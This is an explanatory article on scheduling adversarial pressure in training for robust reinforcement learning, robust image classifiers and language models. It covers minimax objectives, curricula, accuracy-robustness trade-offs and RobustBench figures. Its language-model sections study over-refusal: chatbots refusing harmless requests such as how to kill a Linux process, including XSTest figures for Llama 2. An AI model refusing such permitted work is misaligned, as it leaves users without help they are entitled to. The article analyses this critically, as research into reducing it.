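# Scheduling adversarial pressure during training without inducing excessive caution

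## What is adversarial pressure in training, and when is caution excessive?

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on attacks against it. One process or model, the adversary, chooses inputs, disturbances or tasks that make the system fail. The system, called the learner, adjusts until it fails less often. Engineers use these methods on image classifiers, where an attack is usually a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. They also use them on simulated robots, which an adversary can push or feed false sensor readings, and on language models, where the attack is a hostile prompt.

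Adversarial pressure is how hard an adversary pushes the learner during training. It depends on the strength, frequency and variety of the attacks and on the adversary's goal. Well-aimed pressure makes a learner robust, meaning it keeps working under attack or when conditions change. Pressure can also teach a learner to avoid risks it will almost never meet.

In a hypothetical example, a simulated walking robot earns one point for each time step it stays upright and another for each time step it moves forward, while an adversary shoves it. Shoves topple a walking robot more easily than a standing one, so after enough of them the robot learns to avoid falling by standing still. Similar behavior has appeared in real experiments without an adversary. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), heavy penalties on joint torque and joint speed produced a robot that just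 stood. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), too large a bonus for staying up produced a simulated walker that kept its balance but never took a step.

Developers train chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce something it should withhold. A chatbot trained this way might refuse to tell a user how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) because the request contains the word "kill". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this request as a common test of early chat models. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) paired the harmless "kill a Python process" with "kill a person" to see whether models could tell the two apart. They point out that a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless.

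### The two-player game

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The learner's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game for two players with opposite interests. With the attack budget written in, the problem is:

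$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{B}}\ J(\mu,\nu),\qquad J(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

$\mu$ is the learner's policy and $\nu$ is the adversary's. At each time step $t$, both players observe the state $s_t$. The learner takes action $a^1_t$ and the adversary takes $a^2_t$, then the learner receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. An episode has $T$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The sum of the discounted rewards is the return, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over randomness in the starting state, the environment and the two policies. $\mathcal{B}$ is the attack budget, the set of adversary policies that the trainer permits.

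The inner minimum is the worst that any permitted adversary can do to a given policy. The outer maximum picks the policy whose worst case is best. Pinto and colleagues set the adversary's budget as a limit on force, while Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of disturbances with a maximum radius. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the same max-min problem.

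Solving the game exactly is impractical for anything with many joints, so Pinto and colleagues train the learner for some iterations with the adversary fixed, then train the adversary with the learner fixed, and repeat. The adversary has to keep learning because a learner can overfit to an opponent that never changes. The adversary can also act in ways the learner can't, such as changing the friction of the floor.

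They tried this on five simulated bodies, training 50 policies per task from different random starts. With no adversary at test time, the best adversarially trained half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) scored 5,444, against 5,093 for ordinary training, and the best walker scored 5,854, against 5,418. The hopper and the swimmer scored about 1% lower, and both methods scored a perfect 1,000 on the pendulum. The effect of adversarial pressure on ordinary performance, which is how well a learner does when nobody attacks it, therefore varies, and it depends on how strong the pressure is. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, used deliberately violent forces on 15 simulated tasks and found that the 2017 method, among others, lost ordinary performance.

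### What a trainer can schedule

A pressure schedule is the rule that sets adversarial pressure over the course of training. Much of the skill is in making the choices that $\mathcal{B}$ and $r$ represent in the formula.

The obvious way to vary adversarial pressure is to change its strength. With zero force, training is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as the force limit rises, the learner trains on worse and worse cases. The effect of a given force depends on the task. Reddi and colleagues allowed the adversary 2,000 times less force on a two-link pendulum than on a walker, because anything much larger ruined the pendulum's policy.

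Trainers can also set how often attacks occur, by episode or by time step. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes robustness to occasional adversarial actions from robustness to constant disturbance. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) limit both the size of each disturbance and the number of time steps the adversary can attack. They argue that a robot easily detects attacks that come at every step, and then learns to move defensively in general instead of fixing its weaknesses. The mix of easy and hard episodes matters even without an adversary. In *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025), a humanoid trained mostly at high force levels became worse at walking at low ones, and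 a sampling rule that kept low forces in training prevented this.

An adversary's skill is separate from its strength. A strong adversary that pushes in random directions can do less damage than a weaker one with good timing. Pinto and colleagues found that their adversary pushed a pole in the direction its cart was already moving, because the learner could have countered a push the other way just by slowing down. Reddi and colleagues made skill adjustable by adding a bonus for randomness to the adversary's objective. With a very large bonus the adversary acts at random, and as the bonus shrinks towards zero it becomes as effective as its budget allows.

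Variety is the number of different adversaries the learner trains against. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), a learner trained against a single adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. A learner trained against three adversaries did not show this drop. Judged only by its final training reward, the first learner would have seemed robust.

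The adversary's reward can include terms other than the learner's loss. Zhang and colleagues penalize their adversary for each step at which it attacks. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, penalize theirs in proportion to the force it uses. They want pushes that visibly reduce a four-legged robot's performance but still leave it able to recover.

Trainers can increase difficulty over time with a curriculum, a training order that runs from easy to hard. Some curricula are fixed in advance. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), the hopper trained for 100 iterations with no adversary. Over the next 300, the adversary's strength rose from a tenth of the hopper's strength to equal strength, and training then continued at that level. Other curricula adjust difficulty according to the learner's results.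 *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) uses random variation and random pushes with no adversary. Its difficulty coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1, rises by 0.01 when a robot finishes an episode on its feet and close to its target speed, and falls by 0.01 otherwise.

The rule for changing difficulty can respond more strongly to failure than to success. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) first trains a drone without an adversary, then moves it between stages according to a running average of its success rate. A good batch of episodes moves the average 2% of the way towards the new result, and a bad batch moves it 10%, so the drone advances to harder conditions slowly and returns to easier ones quickly.

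### When caution is excessive

Over-caution means giving up ordinary performance to avoid a threat that is absent or too unlikely to justify the loss. One way to check for it is to compare performance before and after adversarial training, on the same tasks with no adversary. If resources allow, a better baseline is an otherwise identical model trained for just as long without the adversary, because extra training changes ordinary performance too. A drop in performance is over-caution only if the threats expected in use don't justify it.

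Invented numbers for the standing robot illustrate the second step. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, with no discounting. Undisturbed, a walking robot collects 2,000 points and a standing one collects 1,000. Under attack, the walking robot falls after 200 steps on average and collects 400, while the standing robot still collects 1,000. If these are the only two policies available, standing solves the minimax problem because its worst case is 1,000 points and walking's is 400, so training that produces a standing robot has met its objective. Whether standing is a good policy depends on how often the robot will meet such shoves after training.

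Let $p$ be the share of episodes in use that contain the attack, $L$ the return lost in a quiet episode and $G$ the return gained in an attacked one. The caution pays for itself when

$$pG>(1-p)L,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

For the robot, $L$ is 1,000 and $G$ is 600, so standing still makes sense only if more than about 63% of episodes include shoves of that kind. The pure minimax objective is equivalent to setting $p$ to 1. Schott and colleagues reach nearly the same inequality by restricting the adversary so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between ordinary and worst-case return stays achievable. The best policy then switches to a safer action roughly when the worst-case gain exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the ordinary loss, which matches the earlier rule when $\alpha = 1-p$.

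Nobody knows $p$ precisely before a system goes into use, and it can change, since a chatbot with an easy jailbreak will attract more people trying jailbreaks. The returns also have to reflect how serious the harm is. One answer that helps somebody build a weapon may outweigh a very large number of refused questions about Linux, so a visible loss of ordinary performance is a reason to calculate the returns but doesn't by itself show that the caution is excessive.

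Excessive caution is sometimes easy to identify. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) trained four-legged robots under randomly varied physical conditions, again without an adversary. Pacing policies trained this way without velocity feedback generally did worse than policies trained without the variation, except at coping with delayed signals. The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so the pacing policies gave up performance to handle a delay that the robot did not have. Trotting policies reached at most 0.9 metres per second with the variation and 1.1 without it, both in simulation and on the physical robot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) raises the same concern about learned adversaries. If their range is chosen badly, the learner prepares for situations that are unlikely in the real world.

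### Warranted caution and lost ability

Some loss of performance is sensible. Schott and colleagues describe a narrow bridge on which an attack would be disastrous. A robust learner should take another route if one exists and is only slightly worse. If the bridge is the only way across, the learner learns nothing from an adversary strong enough to make it impassable, because no policy succeeds. In their grid-world demonstration, a planner that guards against a wide set of disturbances avoids the path to the goal altogether, but planning against a more restricted adversary produces a policy that reaches the goal and still allows for uncertainty.

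A drop in performance can also mean that the learner has lost the skill or never acquired it, rather than become too cautious. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the learner from doing the task. Long and colleagues found that large random forces early in training made training collapse. When they trained a robot against a learned adversary without their extra constraint, it failed at once on every terrain they tried.

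The literature's terms don't clearly distinguish excessive caution from lost skill. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) attributes a drone's poor results after large jumps in attack strength to its value function (its estimate of future return), which "collapses into overly conservative solutions". That description is based on comparing reward under an unseen spoofing attack, where a low score is equally consistent with lost skill and caution. Using two measurements would distinguish these explanations better than using one.

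| Ordinary performance after training | Performance under the threats expected in use | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| About the same or better | Better | Robustness at no visible cost |
| Worse | Better, by enough to repay the loss | Warranted caution |
| Worse | No better, or better by too little or too rarely to repay the loss | Over-caution, if the learner still has the skill |
| Worse | Worse | Probably lost ability |

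The learner's behavior also helps distinguish caution from collapse. A cautious robot ends the episode standing where it started, while a collapsed one ends it on the floor. For a language model, the equivalent check is whether a missing answer returns when conditions change slightly. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a model that had read demonstrations containing a refusal sentence would not explain how to kill a Python process. It did explain when the demonstrations gave only the reasons for declining, so it had the knowledge in both cases.

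### How far a refusal resembles a standing robot

In language models, a reasonable analogue of standing still is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Benign compliance, the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, measures ordinary performance. Attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the failure the attacker seeks, measures robustness, with a lower rate meaning a more robust model. The same before-and-after comparison works with these two measures.

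The analogy has limits. The robot is rewarded partly for moving forward, so standing still lowers its reward throughout training. Developers often teach refusal, however, by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with desired responses. If those prompts are all harmful, nothing in that training penalises refusing a harmless one. The attacks may also come from a fixed collection written earlier rather than from a live adversary. Finally, people can disagree about whether a request is harmless, but not about whether a robot has fallen over.

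The cause of such refusals is also harder to identify. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns against attributing them to the training method alone, recommends changing the training data, and notes that they have become less prominent over time. Some refusals may come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, rather than from training. Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of their 250 harmless prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

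## Why can training against an adversary cost ordinary performance?

Training against an adversary can reduce ordinary performance for at least three reasons. The training objective may make caution the best policy, the scoring may never penalize caution, or the attacks may be so strong that the learner can't learn anything from them. Each has a different remedy, so a trainer who sees ordinary performance drop needs to know which one caused it.

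### Preparing for attacks that rarely come

In an invented example, a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The direct route returns 10 if no adversary is waiting on it and 0 if one is. The detour always returns 6. The adversary appears in a share $p$ of episodes, and the robot can't tell in advance which ones. The direct route is better when

$$10(1-p)+0\cdot p>6,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<0.4.$$

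If the adversary attacks in every training episode, the robot learns to take the detour, which is the right choice there because the direct route returns nothing. When the robot is then deployed where attacks occur in only 1% of episodes, it still takes the detour and collects 6 per episode, 3.9 less than the direct route would return on average. Longer training or a better algorithm would only make it more certain to take the detour.

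The trainer has to change the problem instead, for example by attacking less often. The attack frequency in training only needs to be on the same side of 40% as the frequency in use. A trainer could attack 30% of episodes, which would give the robot plenty of practice under attack, and the direct route would still be the better choice.

Weaker attacks also give the robot less reason to avoid the direct route. If an attack cuts that route's return to $v$ instead of 0, the break-even point becomes $4/(10-v)$. At $v=5$, the robot should prefer the direct route until attacks reach 80% of episodes. Above $v=6$, it should prefer the direct route even under constant attack.

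The order of training can also matter. A robot that has settled on the detour stops gathering experience of the direct route. If the trainer later reduces the attacks, the detour still returns 6, so the robot may never discover that the direct route is now safe unless it sometimes tries it. A robot that could detect the adversary in advance would not have this problem, because it could take the direct route whenever it was clear. The conflict arises when one policy has to work both with and without the adversary, and the robot can't tell which condition it is in.

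### Refusing at the wrong base rate

A language model deciding whether to answer a prompt is in a similar position, except that the prompt itself carries some evidence. Let $p$ now be the share of prompts that are harmful, $C_H$ the cost of answering a harmful prompt and $C_R$ the cost of refusing a harmless one. The likelihood ratio $\Lambda(x)$ is how many times more common a prompt $x$ is among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the prompt is harmful are

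$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\Lambda(x).$$

Refusing has the lower expected cost when $P(\text{harmful}\mid x)\,C_H$ is greater than $P(\text{harmless}\mid x)\,C_R$. Combining the two gives the rule for refusing:

$$\Lambda(x)>\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_R}{C_H}.$$

Suppose that a harmful response is ten times as bad as a needless refusal. If half of all prompts are harmful, the threshold is 0.1, so the model should refuse a prompt unless it is at least ten times as common among harmless prompts as among harmful ones. If 1% are harmful, the threshold is 9.9, so the model should refuse a prompt only if it is at least about ten times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones.

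Suppose the wording of a question about killing a Linux process is twice as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones. A model suited to an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts refuses it. But if 1% of prompts are harmful, the chance that this question is harmful is about 2%. If a needless refusal counts as one unit of loss and a harmful answer as ten, the expected loss is 0.2 for answering and 0.98 for refusing.

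The rule doesn't always favor answering. If harm is a thousand times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold at a 1% base rate is 0.099, almost the same as for the even mix with harm ten times as bad. A training set with too many attacks therefore has the same effect as an exaggerated estimate of the harm. The formula describes the behavior that the training objective rewards. A language model may follow it only loosely, and doesn't necessarily calculate anything like $\Lambda$.

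### Attackers who adapt

The past frequency of attacks may understate the threat, because attackers respond to the defense, and there is good evidence that they succeed more often once they do. Cai, Du and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) that almost every defense proposed for image classifiers had failed against attackers who took it into account. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists a 2021 defense that kept 71.28% accuracy under the standard attack, but 64.20% when testers added attacks computed on the older model it was built from.

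So $p$ should be a forecast of how often attacks will occur once the system is in use and attackers have had time to study it. Giving attackers that time justifies raising the estimate, but not setting it to 1. In the two-route example, if attacks rose from 1% to 10% of episodes, the direct route would still return 9, compared with 6 for the detour. The refusal example is more sensitive to $p$. The same rise lowers the threshold from 9.9 to 0.9, and the model should then refuse the Linux question.

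An attacker who knows that a model refuses alarming wording will write prompts that look harmless, which pushes $\Lambda$ for those prompts towards 1. Refusing based on wording then catches fewer attackers and still turns away ordinary users. It is better to improve the model's ability to tell attackers from ordinary users.

How far to raise $p$ depends on the system. A service under constant automated attack may receive mostly hostile traffic. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) describe the opposite case, a self-driving car that will pass mostly regular street signs and very few that somebody has altered. They warn that if robustness lowers accuracy on the regular signs, a designer might give up on robustness altogether.

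### When refusing is free

If training never penalizes needless refusals, $C_R$ in the refusal rule is zero, so the threshold is zero at every base rate and refusing everything is optimal. This can happen because the training set contains no harmless prompts, or because the grader checks only whether a reply is harmful. Attacking less often won't help in either case. The trainer has to include harmless prompts and reward the model for answering them.

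A blanket refusal also has the advantage that no attack can change it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with a classifier. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width $\epsilon$ whose labels alternate between positive and negative. An adversary can move an input by up to $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on untouched inputs but is wrong on every attacked one, because a strip with the other label is always within reach. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and it is the best classifier available when every input is attacked.

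That classifier is still penalized for its inflexibility because half the labels are negative, but a model that refuses everything receives no penalty if nobody counts its refusals.

Developers usually start with a model that already answers questions and train it against attacks for a limited time. This training pushes the model toward the shortcut of refusing everything, though it may never get that far. The shortcut is also easy to learn, because one stock reply handles every type of attack, whereas answering harmless prompts and declining the rest requires the model to tell them apart.

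### Attacks too strong to learn from

If the adversary in the two-route example could block both roads, every choice would return 0. Reinforcement learning works by comparing returns, so the robot would not learn to prefer one road to the other, or either road to staying at home, and it would become neither robust nor sensibly cautious.

Schott and colleagues describe the general case. If the attack budget is large enough, the worst attack reduces every action in every state to the same minimum value, so the reward no longer carries any information. Weaker attacks can still do some damage by trapping the learner in a poor region of the environment, but attacks that are too weak add little robustness.

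A single setting for the adversary's strength is harder to choose for a robot than for an image classifier. An attack on a classifier spoils one prediction, but a shove to a robot changes every state that follows, and the effects accumulate. A shove that is harmless on open ground may also knock the robot off a bridge. Schott and colleagues are particularly critical of budgets that let the adversary pick a separate disturbance for every combination of state and action. These budgets tend to produce very hard or impossible tasks and overly conservative policies, so some methods set a separate limit on attacks in each state.

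Classifiers can also perform worse if training starts with full-strength attacks. Cai and colleagues argue that these classifiers seem to overfit to the strong attack, and recommend starting with weak ones.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

The best evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers have tested hundreds of them on the same pictures with the same attack budget. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. The usual budget lets the adversary change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model labels correctly, measures ordinary performance. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack.

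Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no amount of data removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability $q$, say 0.95. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is tiny, about $3/\sqrt{d}$.

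A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the average of all $d$ of them has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Its mean therefore lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on that average. But an adversary who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ can move the mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, while hardly changing the strong feature, which is +1 or −1.

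Their theorem says that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{q}{1-q}\,\delta.$$

Training against an adversary can reduce ordinary performance because some attacked examples look exactly like ordinary ones with the opposite label. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature is misleading, and the classifier must rely on the weak features instead to label them correctly. An attacked example whose strong feature is correct looks the same, but its weak features are wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, and with $q=0.95$ the attacked examples are 19 times as common. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

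Even here, the loss isn't necessarily over-caution. Switching from the 99% classifier to the 95% one loses 4 points of clean accuracy ($L$) and gains at least 76 points under attack ($G$). By the break-even rule $p>L/(L+G)$, the switch is worthwhile once attacks make up about 5% of inputs.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 92.20%. Adversarial training reduced this to 89.64% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2 steps, to 86.54% with a limit of 4, and to 79.57% with a limit of 8. With very few training images, particularly of handwritten digits, adversarial training instead improved clean accuracy, apparently because the attacked images served as extra examples. As the training set grew, the ordinarily trained model improved more and overtook the adversarially trained one.

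### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Zhang and colleagues turned the conflict into a setting that a trainer can adjust. They divide the robust error, the share of examples on which some permitted attack produces a wrong answer, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the edge of another category for an attack to push them over. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

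$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)}\mathcal{L}(f(X),f(X'))\right]$$

Here $X$ is an image, $Y$ is its label and $f$ is the classifier. $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows as its two arguments differ, and $\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)$ is the set of altered images that the attack budget allows. The first term penalizes wrong labels on the unaltered image. The second penalizes the largest change in the classifier's output that any allowed alteration can cause. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy, so it adjusts adversarial pressure without changing the attack budget. In the example with the strips, a very small weight leads to the classifier that distinguishes the strips, and a very large weight leads to the one that always gives the same answer.

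On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64%. On handwritten digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

We can use the break-even rule to ask when each increase in pressure is worth the loss in ordinary performance. Tsipras and colleagues varied how many of the training images were attacked, Zhang and colleagues varied the TRADES weight, and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tested ReBAT, an adversarial training method, with and without a larger pixel limit later in training.

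| Increase in pressure (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attacked share above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images in training: none → half | 92.20% → 84.72% | 0.00% → 37.56% | 17% |
| Attacked images in training: half → all | 84.72% → 79.57% | 37.56% → 41.93% | 54% |
| TRADES weight: 0.1 → 1 | 91.31% → 87.01% | 26.53% → 44.68% | 19% |
| TRADES weight: 1 → 5 | 87.01% → 81.72% | 44.68% → 50.64% | 47% |
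| ReBAT: usual limit → larger limit | 82.09% → 77.57% | 50.72% → 50.91% | 96% |

The last column weights an error on an attacked image the same as any other error, and the experiments used different networks and attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Within each method, though, later pressure lowers clean accuracy more for each point of robustness gained than early pressure does. With its larger limit, ReBAT lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy and gained a fifth of a point of robustness, which would make sense only for a classifier under almost constant attack.

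### The case that both goals are achievable

Yang and colleagues dispute that the conflict is built into real images. They measured how far each image was from the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212 apart on a scale of 0 to 1, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. The smallest gap among their four datasets was in photographs of house numbers, where it was three times the limit after they removed three faulty examples.

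They then proved that if categories are separated, some classifier labels every image correctly, even after a small enough attack. Suppose that any two images from different categories are at least $2r$ apart, and that the classifier gives each new image the label of the category containing the nearest possible image. An attack that moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own category and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

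Tsipras and colleagues' construction lacks this separation. Its normal distributions extend indefinitely, so the two labels overlap. The adversary's limit also has to be at least as large as the gap between their average weak features, whereas the attack limits on real images are much smaller than the gaps between categories. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't intrinsic.

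Their proof shows that a perfect classifier exists, but not how to train one. Applying the rule requires knowing every possible image in each category, including images that nobody has photographed. They acknowledge that measurements on a finite dataset don't guarantee perfect results on all images. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that, even if a perfect classifier exists, the best existing models may owe some of their accuracy to fragile features, which robust training takes away.

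Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy partly because the model generalizes poorly to new images. On CIFAR-10, a model given standard adversarial training had 99.84% clean accuracy on its training images and 83.51% on new ones, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 points for ordinary training. Much of its resistance to attacks also failed to carry over, with accuracy under attack falling from about 93% on training images to 43.51% on new ones.

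Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is a common remedy for this kind of overfitting. On the house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES with a weight of 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. A fixed trade-off between the two would not allow both to rise. Ordinary training with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.66%. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped less, and with standard adversarial training it slightly reduced robustness.

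### More data and larger models

If poor generalization is the main problem, more training images should help. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that larger training samples reduced errors on both clean and attacked images, on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. This is compatible with the earlier finding that robust models fall behind ordinary ones as data increases, because more data can improve both but improve the ordinary model faster.

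Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far scale can go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using the TRADES loss. For synthetic images of perfect quality, their formula for the loss is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

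where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ remains however large they get. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. With existing methods, getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of 2024.

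Part of the remaining error seems to come from the test itself. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because about 10% of those images no longer fitted their original labels. One attack altered a picture of a horse so much that people no longer called it a horse. A classifier could score 100% only by giving labels that people disagree with. This qualifies the separation argument, because an attack within the usual limit can change what people see even when the original images are far apart in pixel values.

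### Where accuracy stands in 2026

CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench, as of April 2026, show improvement on both measures. The 2018 model comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which made adversarial training with strong attacks the standard defense. The 2023 model comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

| Model | Extra synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
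|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model still ranked first in April 2026. Work on smaller networks continues, with lower accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* proposed a training method in 2025 that reached 82.63% clean and 51.00% robust accuracy, beating ReBAT by about half a point on clean images and a quarter of a point under attack. Another approach combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one. A 2024 combination on RobustBench has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, so it gives up some robustness for accuracy on clean images.

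The ordinary model in the table has only modest accuracy, which makes the remaining loss of accuracy look small. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with better ordinary ones. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 99.50% clean accuracy. The robust models with the usual pixel limit average 12.0 points below it, and 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

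Adversarial training lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, adversarially trained models score an average of 17.5 points below ordinary models of similar design, or 14.0 points counting only exact matches. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average gap is 8.5 points, though the adversary could change each pixel by only half as much. One adversarially trained ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than the ordinary model of the same design. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published work with varying training recipes, so small differences mean little, but the varying recipes don't explain average gaps this large.

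These figures can also be used to estimate what share of images attackers would have to alter before a robust model made fewer errors overall than an ordinary one. Against the ordinary model in the table, that share is about 15% for the 2018 model and about 1.5% for the 2024 model, though the 2024 model is larger and had far more training data. Against the 99.50% model, the share for the 2024 model is about 7%, assuming that attacks would defeat the 99.50% model completely. On CIFAR-100, the best entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 96.08% clean accuracy. On the same assumption, the share there is about a third.

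## Should attacks start weak and grow stronger?

Full-strength attacks may leave a learner with nothing to learn from, so one approach is to start with weak attacks and strengthen them as the learner improves. The results are mixed. In several experiments a gradual increase did no better than constant pressure, and in some it did worse. Schedules that respond to the learner's results, and ease off when it struggles, have worked better.

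### Image classifiers

Curriculum Adversarial Training (Cai et al., 2018) strengthens the attack during training by giving it more steps, while keeping the same limit on how much each pixel can change. Each step alters the image slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, so an attack with more steps finds a more damaging change. Training begins with unaltered images, then uses a one-step attack, then a two-step attack, and so on, up to seven steps on CIFAR-10. The trainer adds a step when accuracy against all the attacks used so far has not improved for ten passes through the training data.

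As training moved to stronger attacks, the classifiers lost their resistance to weaker ones. On photographs of house numbers, one model resisted the six-step attack almost perfectly after the seven-step stage of training, but its accuracy against that attack fell below 10% during the nine-step stage. Cai and colleagues therefore put attacks of every strength used so far into each batch of training images, in equal numbers. This raised the model's accuracy against the attacks it had trained on from 10.72% to 79.02%. Against a wider set of attacks, some with up to 100 steps, its accuracy was only 0.43%.

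They closed that gap by rounding every pixel to one of 16 levels before passing the image to the classifier. Their best CIFAR-10 model combined the increasing difficulty, the mixing and the rounding. It kept 69.27% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.18% for a model trained on constant strong attacks. Its clean accuracy was 90.36%, about 5 points below the same network with ordinary training.

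These figures are mainly of historical interest. Increasing the difficulty alone scored 41.40% under attack, worse than constant strong attacks, so it can't explain the improvement by itself. Rounding also interferes with the step-by-step search the attacks depend on, which can make a model look more robust than it is. TRADES, a year newer, scores much lower on RobustBench's standard test, so the 2018 figure probably owes a good deal to attacks that were too weak.

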